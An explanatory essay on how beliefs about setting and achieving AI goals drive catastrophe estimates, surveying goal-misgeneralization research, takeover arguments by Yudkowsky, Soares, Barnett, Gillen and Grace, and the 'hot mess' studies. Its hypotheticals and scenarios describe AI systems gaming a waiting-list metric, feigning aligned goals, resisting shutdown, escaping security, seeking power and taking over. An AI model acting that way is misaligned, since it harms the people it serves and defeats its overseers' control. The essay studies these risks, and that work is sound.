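# How Beliefs About Setting and Achieving AI Goals Shape Estimates of Catastrophe

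## What does it mean for a goal to be hard to set or hard to achieve?

Researchers, executives and forecasters publish widely varying estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Nearly all of these estimates depend on two beliefs, which the forecaster often leaves unstated. One is about how hard it is to give an AI the goal its makers intend. The other is about how hard it is for an AI to achieve a complicated result in the real world, whatever its goal.

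Suppose a hospital manager tells an AI to cut waiting times and gives it access to the booking system. A month later the average wait on the list has halved, because the AI has removed the patients who had waited longest. In a sense the AI worked well, since it found the right records and edited them without breaking anything, but nobody got treated any sooner.

Now suppose the AI does pursue earlier treatment, as the manager intended, but fails, and patients wait as long as before. It books operating theatres on days when no anaesthetist is free, sends letters to old addresses, and draws up a new timetable that the surgeons find unworkable and abandon for the old one.

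Human staff have done something similar to deleting the patients. The National Audit Office's *Inappropriate adjustments to NHS waiting lists* covers hospital trusts in the UK's National Health Service that had improperly altered their lists, including six that the auditors had already named and three that came to light later. The trusts were trying to hit government targets, and the changes affected some 6,000 patients, according to Accountancy Age's *NHS waiting lists 'manipulated'* (2001). *What's measured is what matters*, an analysis of such targets in England, attributes the problem to synecdoche, the assumption that a part can stand for the whole. Here the part was the length of a waiting list, which ministers could count, and the whole was good care.

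### Setting the goal

*Specification difficulty* is how hard it is to get an AI to pursue the goal its makers intend. It includes both stating the goal, whether as an instruction, a scoring rule or a set of examples, and training a system that adopts the stated goal.

The hospital manager stated the goal badly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses the established term "specification gaming" for cases like this, where the designer's specification has an unforeseen flaw. The paper itself is about a different problem, in which the specification is correct but the trained system competently pursues some other goal.

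An AI can learn the wrong goal even when it is rewarded only for the right one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the intended goal exactly. But the coin was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, playing as skilfully as before. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, and "go right" appears to be easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels helped a great deal, but this fix was easy partly because the researchers knew which confusion to look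 for.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) sets out the standard argument for existential catastrophe in order to look for holes in it. She too lists finding an acceptable goal and giving a powerful AI any specific goal as separate obstacles. She also doubts that specification is a matter of pass or fail, since people's values differ from one another and nobody knows how close an AI's goal must be to a human one. Image generators, which learn from examples what a face looks like, hardly ever leave off the nose, and she suspects that AI could learn human values about as well. Her reservation is about a system that understands its situation and feigns the intended goal until it is free to act, because its real goal could be any distance from the human one. Two forecasters may therefore agree that perfect specification is hopeless and still disagree about how hard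 specification is, because one of them thinks a near miss is fine.

An AI that deletes patients from a waiting list may have misunderstood the manager. If it didn't know what a waiting list is for, a sentence of explanation would fix the problem. But it may have known that the manager would disapprove and deleted the patients anyway, because training had instilled a drive to lower the number. An AI clever enough to be dangerous would probably know what its makers meant, as people sometimes object, but this rules out only the misunderstanding, since an AI can understand people's intentions without acting on them.

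Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), relies on a version of this distinction. It reserves "misalignment" for harm that an AI knowingly causes against its developer's intent. If an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, the plan classes that as a "mistake". Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most mistakes, because no adversary is trying to defeat the tests. They use "knowingly" broadly, to include biases that a system has learned as something like an instinct. Forecasters often use *misaligned AI* more loosely, to mean any AI that pursues something its makers did not intend. The list-trimming AI is misaligned by that definition, regardless of what it knows.

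### Achieving the goal

*Achievement difficulty* is how hard it is for an AI to bring about a complex real-world result that it is pursuing. It depends on what the AI knows as well as how clever it is. The hospital AI that booked theatres without anaesthetists may have had an excellent scheduling algorithm but lacked a fact that every ward nurse knew.

How hard a goal is to achieve also depends on how other people respond. In *assisted achievement*, the AI works with human help and permission, as in an ordinary job. The manager hands over passwords, someone notices the misdirected letters and corrects the addresses, and the surgeons agree to try the new timetable a second time. In *opposed achievement*, people try to prevent the result. Once the manager has discovered the deletions and wants to switch the AI off, it can carry on only by hiding its work, keeping access that she is trying to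 revoke, or finding another computer to run on. The people who used to make up for its weaknesses now look for those weaknesses so they can stop it.

Many forecasters think assisted achievement is easy, or soon will be, and opposed achievement is hard. They can therefore expect AI to do most office work within a few years and still give takeover a low probability. Developers can also deliberately make opposed achievement harder without improving the AI's goal. Shah and colleagues plan a second line of defence in case training has produced a misaligned model. It involves treating the AI as an untrusted insider, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

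The two kinds of difficulty are less separate than they look, however, because people who don't suspect an AI's aims are misaligned will still help it as they would a colleague. Grace's outline includes a route to catastrophe in which AI systems gather power and resources gradually, with no sudden attack. In the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with society-wide risks from AI, raises a related worry about people handing more and more power to AI as it automates the economy. If AI gains control this way, people may not begin to oppose it until it has done most of what it needs to achieve its goals.

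### Failures of capability and failures of aim

The two kinds of failure are easiest to tell apart when a trained system meets a situation unlike its training. Engineers usually treat robustness, the ability to cope with such situations, as a single quantity, the drop in performance when conditions change. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposes two quantities instead, one for capability and one for alignment. The note concerns "mesa-optimisers", trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach some objective, which may not be the one that training rewarded. In an unfamiliar setting, such a system can score badly either because it breaks or because it competently pursues the wrong objective.

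On this view, more robustness is not always an improvement. Suppose the list-trimming AI is moved to a second hospital with different software. If its capabilities do not carry over, it produces error messages and the staff go back to doing the bookings by hand. If they do, it deletes patients there too, and Mikulik adds that a sufficiently capable system might hinder attempts to shut it down. He suggests that for some systems, people should prefer total confusion to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. Langosco and colleagues also consider such competence more dangerous, because incompetence risks only accidents, while an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

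Mikulik conceded that he had no obvious way to measure either axis. Langosco and colleagues later offered a formal test. Take the path τ that an agent follows through its environment and work out how probable that path is on two hypotheses. One, *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ), averages over agents that each pursue some reward. The other, *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ), averages over "devices", meaning policies that optimise nothing. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment while, on average over its paths,

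*p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) > *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ).

In plain terms, the agent does badly at the task but still looks like it has a goal. The researchers computed both quantities only in a small gridworld. Even in CoinRun, the agent's behaviour didn't settle which goal it had learned, because an agent trying to "go right" would act much like one trying to "go to the tall wall at the end". Further experiments favoured "go right".

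With language models, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure a neighbouring distinction. They put the same question to a model at least thirty times and split its error into two terms:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's error can come from bias, meaning it keeps giving the same wrong answer, or from variance, meaning its wrong answers differ between attempts. Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or acted. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and, in a noisy trend, less consistent on the hardest. The researchers therefore predict more industrial accidents and less consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal.

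If that finding holds up, it should lower estimates of the probability of takeover, though the inference takes many steps. The measure is a *share* of the error, so it can rise even as a model makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. A model that picks the same wrong answer in a chemistry quiz thirty times in a row is biased in the statistical sense, which is quite different from having a goal. The models also date from 2025.

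### Four combinations of belief

Mikulik's axes describe a single system, but a forecaster needs a more general view that covers AI systems nobody has built yet. The difficulty of setting a goal and the difficulty of achieving it can serve as similar axes for that view. Rating each difficulty as high or low gives four outlooks.

| | Achieving goals is easy for AI | Achieving goals is hard for AI |
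|---|---|---|
| **Goals are hard to set** | Takeover: misaligned AI gains lasting control over humanity's future | Fizzle with accidents: AI often goes wrong, and people contain the damage |
| **Goals are easy to set** | Benign automation: AI does much of the world's work, broadly as people want | Quiet fizzle: AI does as it is told and changes less than its makers hoped |

"Fizzle" here means AI's progress or impact levels off well short of transforming civilisation. AI could still be unsafe in the bottom row, because the people who set its goals may intend harm.

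The columns don't distinguish assisted from opposed achievement, and many forecasters think the first is easy and the second is hard. They belong in the left-hand column when the subject is the economy and in the right-hand column when it is takeover. If they also think goals are hard to set, they will probably forecast rapid automation with a series of scandals, shutdowns and repairs, which appears in none of the four cells.

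### What a catastrophe estimate measures

A *catastrophe estimate* is a published probability that AI causes extinction, permanent human disempowerment or a comparable disaster. People in the field often call it "p(doom)". It expresses someone's belief about an event without precedent, so it can't be based on a record of past cases, as an estimate for house fires can. Readers need to know which outcome an estimate counts and by what date, because the same number can mean different things. For example, the figure of 10% appeared in three places in 2026 with three different meanings.

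The L.A. Times reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who helped develop the two-dimensional picture of robustness and now works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The article's opening summary gives the period as "this decade", which is about four years rather than ten.

In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely extinction *or* similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. As Portfolio reports it, the question concerned future AI development in general and set no deadline. A minority with very high answers pulled the mean above the median, so a headline about this one survey could use either figure.

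According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a panel of 272 experts convened by MIT researchers judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the panel's definition of catastrophe included losses above US$100 billion, which a bad hurricane can cause.

End dates matter as much as definitions. If Hubinger's risk were exactly 10% per decade and stayed constant, it would compound to about 54% by 2100 (1 − 0.9<sup>7.4</sup>). That conversion isn't a reliable forecast, because the danger may well be concentrated in the years when AI first becomes powerful enough to cause it. But a ten-year figure can't be compared with a century figure without some assumption about how the risk is spread over time. Some warnings give no number to convert. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic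 and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Humanity could survive such a loss of control.

Two estimates can still be compared in a limited way when one event includes the other. IDM also cites an earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, which put the probability of extinction from AI this century near 3%. Hubinger's figure is more than three times as high for the same outcome over a much shorter period. Extending the deadline cannot lower the probability, so the different dates don't explain the gap. Some of it may reflect what people learned about AI between the two estimates, and the rest is real disagreement.

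## Why do some forecasters expect AI to take over?

Forecasters who expect a takeover generally think that an AI's goals are hard to set and that a capable AI will achieve its goals easily. The best-known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The "It" in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. They mean the title literally for any superintelligence built with something like current methods.

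The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a magazine article on the debate, identifies three explicit premises in the book: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this is doomed. The first premise concerns achievement difficulty, and the second concerns specification difficulty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper that covers many other dangers too, also describes takeover risk as the risk that AI is both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it.

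Barnett and Gillen (2024) give a longer version of the argument in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*. Both worked at MIRI but were not writing on its behalf. They wanted to give a more cohesive picture than "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. Together, these works rely on five premises.

| Premise | The belief behind it | What follows if it is false |
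|---|---|---|
| Useful AI will pursue goals | Achievement: hard results require a system that pursues them | AI remains a tool, and the danger lies in its users |
| Training leaves AI with goals its makers did not intend | Specification | Powerful AI does broadly what people want |
| Most ambitious goals reward gaining power and avoiding shutdown | Specification: this is what makes a wrong goal dangerous | Wrong goals do limited harm, as with the trimmed waiting list |
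| A sufficiently capable AI can overcome human opposition | Achievement | People catch the AI and switch it off |
| The result is permanent | Achievement: the AI keeps what it has taken | People recover and try again |

A forecaster can accept everything in the table about achievement and still expect no takeover if they think training will produce the intended goals. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call this the "alignment survival story", though they doubt it will happen. A forecaster who expects every powerful AI to be misaligned can also expect no takeover if they think people will always be able to stop it.

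### Useful AI will pursue goals

Barnett and Gillen start from the work that people will want AI to do, such as curing cancer. Nobody knows the steps, so people can only describe the result to the AI, for example a treatment that removes every cancer cell from a patient and does no other harm. The AI will meet obstacles that nobody foresaw, and a system that keeps finding ways around them is, for practical purposes, pursuing a goal. Barnett and Gillen accept that an AI can write simple code and be useful and safe, but such an AI won't dramatically speed up science. Their benchmark for a dramatic speedup is thirtyfold, at which point the AI is doing about 97% of the work (1 − 1/30).

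Many readers dislike talk of what an AI "wants". *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines the word by behaviour. An AI wants something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes, whether or not it feels anything. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post on the book, questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. The post grants that a crafty AI that set out to destroy humanity could succeed, so its objection is not about how powerful AI might become.

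Grace's more detailed objection is that pursuing goals comes in degrees. The range runs from a thermostat to a "utility maximiser", which always takes whichever action best serves a single scale of values. In between, she imagines a machine that reliably tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes of the form "if X, then Y". It would never find a strange new way to tidy houses, because it isn't searching for one. Businesses might well prefer machines like this, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

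Barnett and Gillen's reasoning suggests that reflexes cover situations somebody anticipated, while new science consists largely of unanticipated ones. If so, how far an AI pursues goals will depend on how much of the work people give it resembles curing cancer rather than housework. But a few systems doing work like curing cancer might be enough for a catastrophe.

### Training leaves it with the wrong ones

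Developers train an AI by adjusting it until it behaves well, and many different goals produce the same good behaviour. The CoinRun agent that learned to run right is a small example. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a written conversation, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a human example. A child whose parents punish him for stealing learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". Most people acquire some real aversion to theft, but a few learn only to avoid getting caught, and the difference may not show until they can steal without fear of punishment.

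Barnett and Gillen add that an AI doing new science has to learn facts and skills as it goes. So the system that finishes the project differs from the one its makers tested, and its goals may have shifted along with its abilities. They think this would be a problem even if people knew exactly what to tell the AI to do.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, according to Lawfare's review of their book. Evolution favoured organisms that survived and reproduced, yet it produced humans who crave ice cream and Doritos. Training that favours helpful and honest behaviour could likewise produce AIs with strange preferences that appear only in new situations.

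The philosopher William MacAskill objected to a different part of the argument in his own review. He takes the classic argument to be that acceptable goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so an AI will probably end up with an unacceptable one. He replies that we can infer little about which goals are likely from what most possible goals are like. Most directions in which he could point a gun would miss the target, but that is little evidence about whether he would hit it if he aimed. He also thinks engineers have tools for shaping goals that evolution lacked.

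Defenders of the argument answer that a company can reward an AI for behaviour that people approve of, but nobody knows how to specify a reward that would reliably make it care about what people care about. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger, a member of MIRI's staff, agrees about the engineers' tools but restates the case without appealing to evolution or counting possible goals. He argues that training for success tends to produce a jumble of drives that happen to produce good performance together during training. Developers who see bad behaviour patch it without understanding the cause, so the patches fail in unfamiliar conditions. His example is a model that behaves well after painstaking work by its developers, until a user switches to Portuguese.

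MacAskill's gun example does not rebut this version of the argument, which is about how training works and doesn't depend on what most goals are like. This version does depend on facts about real models, so it can be tested against evidence in a way that the counting argument could not.

Forecasters also disagree about how closely an AI's goals must match what people want. Yudkowsky demands less than his critics sometimes suppose. He wrote in 2022 that he would settle for a powerful AI that did one hugely useful piece of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Grace, who compares learning values to learning faces, expects training to land fairly close to what people want. Yudkowsky, in a comment that Bensinger quotes, does not expect a near miss. An AI could get parts of human values roughly right in familiar situations and still give its highest rating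 to an outcome far outside those situations that is nothing like what people hoped for. An image generator that produces ordinary faces stays close to its examples, but a system searching for the best possible outcome has a reason to move away from them. Grace's comparison is much weaker if AI searches that hard, so this dispute also depends on how single-mindedly AI will pursue its goals.

Some people hope that even a badly misaligned AI would care about humans a little and spare them. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, replies that this small preference would have to coexist with all the AI's other preferences. Just as people who like nature might still want to rid it of larvae that eat other animals alive, an AI that liked humans would probably want to change them.

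### Most ambitious goals reward power

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that the same intermediate steps are useful for very different final goals. Money, computers and energy help with almost any goal, and an AI can't pursue its goal once people have switched it off. The supplement's *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?* illustrates this with mining. Humans evolved with no interest in what lies a hundred metres underground, but they dig enormous pits because so many things they want require metal. Goals that look compatible can also conflict over resources. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could settle on red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, each has a reason to take the other's share.

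Grace doubts that this gets as far as takeover. She would like some good romance, and ruling the universe might help, but it would be so expensive and difficult that the idea is laughable. A rough calculation shows what her objection turns on. Suppose an AI can get results worth *C* by staying within the rules. A successful takeover would bring results worth *T*, and a failed one would bring nothing, because people would shut the AI down. If its chance of success is *p*, attempting a takeover is worthwhile only if

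*p* × *T* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*T*.

If ruling the universe would improve Grace's love life by 5%, she should try only if her chance of success is above 95%. An AI that wanted as much of something as possible might get a thousand times more of it by taking over, and then a chance slightly better than one in a thousand would be enough. The goal that training has produced determines *C*/*T*, the chance of success the AI needs, and the AI's abilities determine *p*, the chance it has. So a forecaster can't judge how dangerous a wrong goal is without also judging achievement difficulty.

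An AI with short-term goals would have a high *C*/*T* as well. Grace says that someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time accumulating resources for better chess. She sees limited commercial reason to train AI to care about the next century, since people rarely plan that far ahead. But a project like curing cancer may take years, and she accepts that training for fairly short-term goals might accidentally produce long-term ones.

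MacAskill has suggested that even a misaligned superintelligence might be safe if it disliked risk, since it might prefer a reliable deal with humans to a gamble on taking over. Bensinger replies that leaving humans in charge is also a gamble, because they might build another AI that threatens the first. He also does not expect an AI to keep its side of a deal once it is strong enough to break it. In terms of the inequality, he thinks *C* is less secure than it looks and *p* will rise over time. The deal is therefore most useful while the AI is still weak, and MacAskill has proposed deals with roughly human-level systems to buy time for research.

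### A capable AI can overcome opposition

Yudkowsky and Soares believe a superintelligence would win, but they don't claim to know how. Adler's review, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that they distinguish "hard calls", about the path events will take, from "easy calls", about where events will end up. For example, anyone can predict that Stockfish, a leading chess program, will beat an amateur, even though nobody can predict its moves.

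In chess, however, both players start with the same pieces. In a conflict with AI, humans would start with the property, the armies and the power stations, and Grace sees no reason to think that an advantage in intelligence must eventually outweigh all the others. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. On the figures she cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She attributes human power mostly to knowledge shared and accumulated over generations. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the exceptional scientist John von Neumann working on it, so an AI somewhat smarter than him shouldn't be able to do it in an afternoon.

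She also thinks the AI would face people with the best AI tools of the day, who might refuse to let it own property or hold positions of trust. Its chance of achieving its goals against their opposition therefore depends partly on how suspicious they are.

But AI systems may not need overwhelming intelligence to take over if there are enough of them. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a blog post from before the current generation of AI, describes how human-level systems could win by quickly coming to rival human civilisation in total population and resources. This fits Grace's account of human success, which puts numbers and cooperation ahead of individual brilliance. She thinks AI systems that together amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann probably couldn't take over, while systems that amounted to a million human civilisations probably could. That leaves a vast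 range in between, and whether AI could take over also depends on how much of its thinking serves its own ends.

Barnett and Gillen's case doesn't require superintelligence either. An AI that does years' worth of research will have many opportunities to take an irreversible step, and restricting it tightly enough to remove them would also make it much less useful. They think such an AI could probably escape realistic security measures. Bensinger adds that companies hurry to connect their strongest systems to the internet, unlike the isolated, heavily guarded AI discussed in older debates. On this view, people will have handed over many of the advantages that Grace expects them to keep.

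Grace's objection about corporations applies to the whole argument. Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from humanity's, and they can do far more than any individual. If those facts were enough for catastrophe, corporations would already have caused one. A defender can reply that corporations consist of people, who rein them in, or that they are not smart or coherent enough, but Grace points out that the argument then has to rest on those differences. This is a good objection to anyone who infers disaster directly from bad goals. It applies less to Yudkowsky and Soares, who devote a chapter, "We'd Lose", to how AI could beat humanity.

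### There is no second attempt

Engineers normally learn from accidents. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that the first serious failure of an AI able to kill everyone would leave nobody to learn from it, so people have to succeed on what he called the "first critical try". Practice on weaker systems helps less than it might, because those systems never have to choose whether to take over. Bensinger compares this to testing a general's loyalty. Even if the general's army grows by only one soldier a day, the tests he passes while too weak to stage a coup aren't a reliable guide to what he will do once he can. Yudkowsky also thinks the leading developer can't just wait, because he expected five others to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first.

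MacAskill thinks gradual progress changes this. Humans would first align or control a system slightly below human level, then use it to help with a slightly stronger one, and so on. This plan depends heavily on the speed of progress. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress will happen in one, though he gives a 10–20% probability to much larger jumps.

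Bensinger doubts that AI assistants or gradual progress will help much. He expects the assistants to admit that they are stumped, to make visibly no progress, to mislead their users unintentionally, or to be clever enough to see that helping is against their own interests. He writes that gradual progress improves the odds in the way that driving off a 200-foot cliff is better than driving off a 2,000-foot one. MacAskill asked in reply how anyone can be so *confident* that all this work, including work by AI, will fall short. His question seems fair. The lack of a second attempt makes failure final, but a forecaster still needs separate reasons to think that the first attempt will fail.

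### Sudden takeover and gradual loss of control

People who accept all five premises can still imagine very different futures. In the version Yudkowsky favoured in 2022, one system secretly develops overwhelming technology and everyone dies within the same second. The book's scenario is slower. Another review titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarises it as follows. An AI raises resources through fraud and theft, then releases a pathogen that only it can partly cure. Desperate institutions give it more and more computing power to treat the sick, and it uses some of this to build robots that can replace human workers. Bensinger notes that the AI in this story stalls at around human-level ability. The book does this partly to show that a takeover doesn't require an explosion in intelligence.

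Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" (2019) describes two ways people could lose control of the future without any single AI seizing it. In the first, AI makes society better at whatever is easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, while aims that are harder to measure, such as actual safety, fall behind. Human reasoning gradually loses influence over society's direction. In the second, training favours systems that seek influence, because seeking influence is a good way to perform well. These systems behave well as long as that is useful to them. Then a war or other shock causes many of them to fail at once, and people find that they can no longer manage without the AI.

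In Christiano's scenario, AI systems gain most of their power through assisted achievement, so a forecaster who thinks no AI could win a fight against humanity can dismiss the pathogen scenario and still worry about this one. Grace doubts this route because, if companies own the AI and keep what it earns, the systems themselves may accumulate very little power, however much work they do.

The warnings would also differ between the two stories. Christiano has long been the leading advocate of the view that AI will progress smoothly, but by Bensinger's account he put the probability of a sudden jump at 30% in 2018. In 2022 he said he might raise that to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, which he later did.

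### What probabilities do they give?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. An estimate of catastrophe also depends on how likely someone is to build it. They are campaigning for an international ban, and a reader who shared their view of the technology but expected the ban to succeed could give quite a low estimate.

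Readers who sympathize with Yudkowsky and Soares are often less certain than they are. *Book Review*, a long post on the forum LessWrong, agrees with the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) after adding "probably" before "dies". *I enjoyed most of IABIED* recommends the book as the best explanation of the basic case for a general audience but remains unpersuaded, arguing that it leaves crucial counterarguments unanswered. Grace concluded in 2022 that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

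In his exchange with Bensinger after the book came out, MacAskill called the risk of an AI takeover "high, but not extremely high", giving 1–40% as an example. He put his own estimate of existential risk from AI at 1–10%, depending on the exact definition. Bensinger cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as giving humanity roughly even odds of survival, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike as putting those odds anywhere from 10% to 90%. None of these figures has an end date. MacAskill attributes much of the difference between himself and more worried colleagues to his expectation that AI will speed up its own development less than they think.

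## What do forecasters expect if goals are easy to set, or hard to achieve?

The argument for takeover depends on the assumptions that goals are hard to set and that AI achieves its goals easily. Forecasters who reject either assumption expect a different future, but they seldom expect a safe one. An AI too unreliable to carry out a plan can still cause an accident, and a dictator can do a lot of harm with an AI that does exactly what he says.

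### AI disappoints

Forecasters who think AI will struggle to get much done may expect it to fizzle. Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak describe one such scenario, "AI-Fizzle", in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), without predicting it. In this scenario, AI progress soon stalls. AI takes over some jobs and makes people more productive, but it never matters as much as the Industrial Revolution or the computer. Aaronson and Barak compare it to nuclear power, which excited people at first but left most of its promise unfulfilled, arguably for political reasons more than technical ones. Politics could also hold AI back, or making AI more reliable could become so expensive that people remain cheaper for most jobs.

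Reliability could be very hard to achieve because the chance of a mistake grows with each step of a job. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will get through a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>). To raise that to 90%, it has to get each step right about 99.9% of the time, which means making a tenth as many mistakes. This assumes that the AI never catches its own errors, and one that does could be much more reliable.

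AI has improved quickly in the three years since Aaronson and Barak wrote, so a halt "fairly soon" looks less likely than it did then. The argument about cost doesn't depend on a halt, but it would fail if AI came to do long, complicated jobs reliably for much less than people charge.

A fizzle requires only that goals are hard to achieve. If they are also hard to set, the AI people do use will often do the wrong thing, like deleting patients' names from a waiting list. But it won't be able to stop people from noticing and putting the names back.

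### The hot mess hypothesis

AI could be very capable and still be bad at pursuing a goal for long. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher now at Anthropic, pointed out that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint on a system's behaviour. He thinks this constraint gets harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and therefore more complex. His "hot mess theory of intelligence" predicts that smarter agents behave less coherently, whereas most work on misaligned AI assumes that a superintelligence would be very coherent.

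Sohl-Dickstein's evidence came from a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent with the second. The survey measured people's impressions, and a large company may look messier than a worm just because people can see more of what it does.

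Even if the impressions are right, it doesn't follow that smarter AI would be a weaker opponent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a rough rule that Sohl-Dickstein himself proposed:

effective capability ≈ total capability × fraction applied coherently.

If an AI's total capability rises tenfold while the coherent fraction halves, its effective capability still rises fivefold. An AI gets worse at achieving its goals only if its coherence falls by a larger factor than its capability grows, and a survey that ranks agents can't show whether this happens.

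Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues have since looked for the pattern in real models. They divide errors into bias and variance, as described earlier, and call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". A model that always makes the same mistake scores 0, and one whose mistakes follow no pattern scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was highly incoherent on a question about being disconnected because it responded differently almost every time.

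Hägele and colleagues consider the link between longer reasoning and less consistent errors their most robust finding. Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the link. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were about as accurate as the shorter ones but substantially less consistent.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation that has nothing to do with the models. For many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. The researchers also found that when they gave models a larger budget for reasoning, accuracy improved and, for every model except Sonnet 4, errors became slightly more consistent. So longer reasoning doesn't seem to cause incoherence by itself, but it may be a sign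 that the model is struggling with the question.

Forecasters care most about models more capable than today's, but the evidence about how scale affects coherence is weaker. According to the paper's abstract, larger, more capable models were more incoherent in several settings. The LessWrong writer RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the larger ones were less incoherent on four out of five groups of questions and slightly more incoherent on the hardest group.

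RobertM also thinks the definition is misleading, and notes that a rock is extremely coherent by it. Suppose an old model has a total error of 0.50, of which 0.20 is variance, and a new model has a total error of 0.05, of which 0.04 is variance. Error-incoherence has doubled from 40% to 80%, but nobody would ordinarily call the new model less coherent when it has a tenth of the error.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it over a long series of steps. This would support the view that goals are easy to set but hard to achieve, rather than the combination of beliefs that predicts accidents and misaligned goals. RobertM replies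 that a small model misses the lowest point because it lacks the ability to find it, so its failure isn't evidence about what a highly capable system would try to do.

The researchers still worry that developers will state the wrong objective. They expect more capable models to act less randomly and to learn the stated objective more reliably. That leaves the gap between the objective developers stated and the one they intended, and a capable model will consistently pursue the stated one.

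In a reply, one of the researchers accepted part of RobertM's criticism, agreeing that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The paper now uses "error-incoherence", which is harder to confuse with the ordinary word.

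Suppose the hypothesis is right anyway. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that sets out to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Accidents like this could kill many people but probably wouldn't cause extinction, so a forecaster who expected AIs to be hot messes would give a much lower catastrophe estimate than one who expected takeover. The estimate shouldn't fall to zero, because AIs might drive humans out without a single, consistent plan, as humans do to other species. Another participant in the discussion of RobertM's post observes that humans may well be less coherent than nematode worms, but that an emerging civilisation of orcas would much rather have the worms as neighbours.

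Developers may also find ways to make AI more consistent. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. If half of a model's error were variance, averaging 32 answers would reduce variance to about 3% of the remaining error. An AI acting in the world usually can't do this, because it can't repeat an irreversible action. It can check its plans before acting, though, and companies are working hard to build AI that stays on course through long projects.

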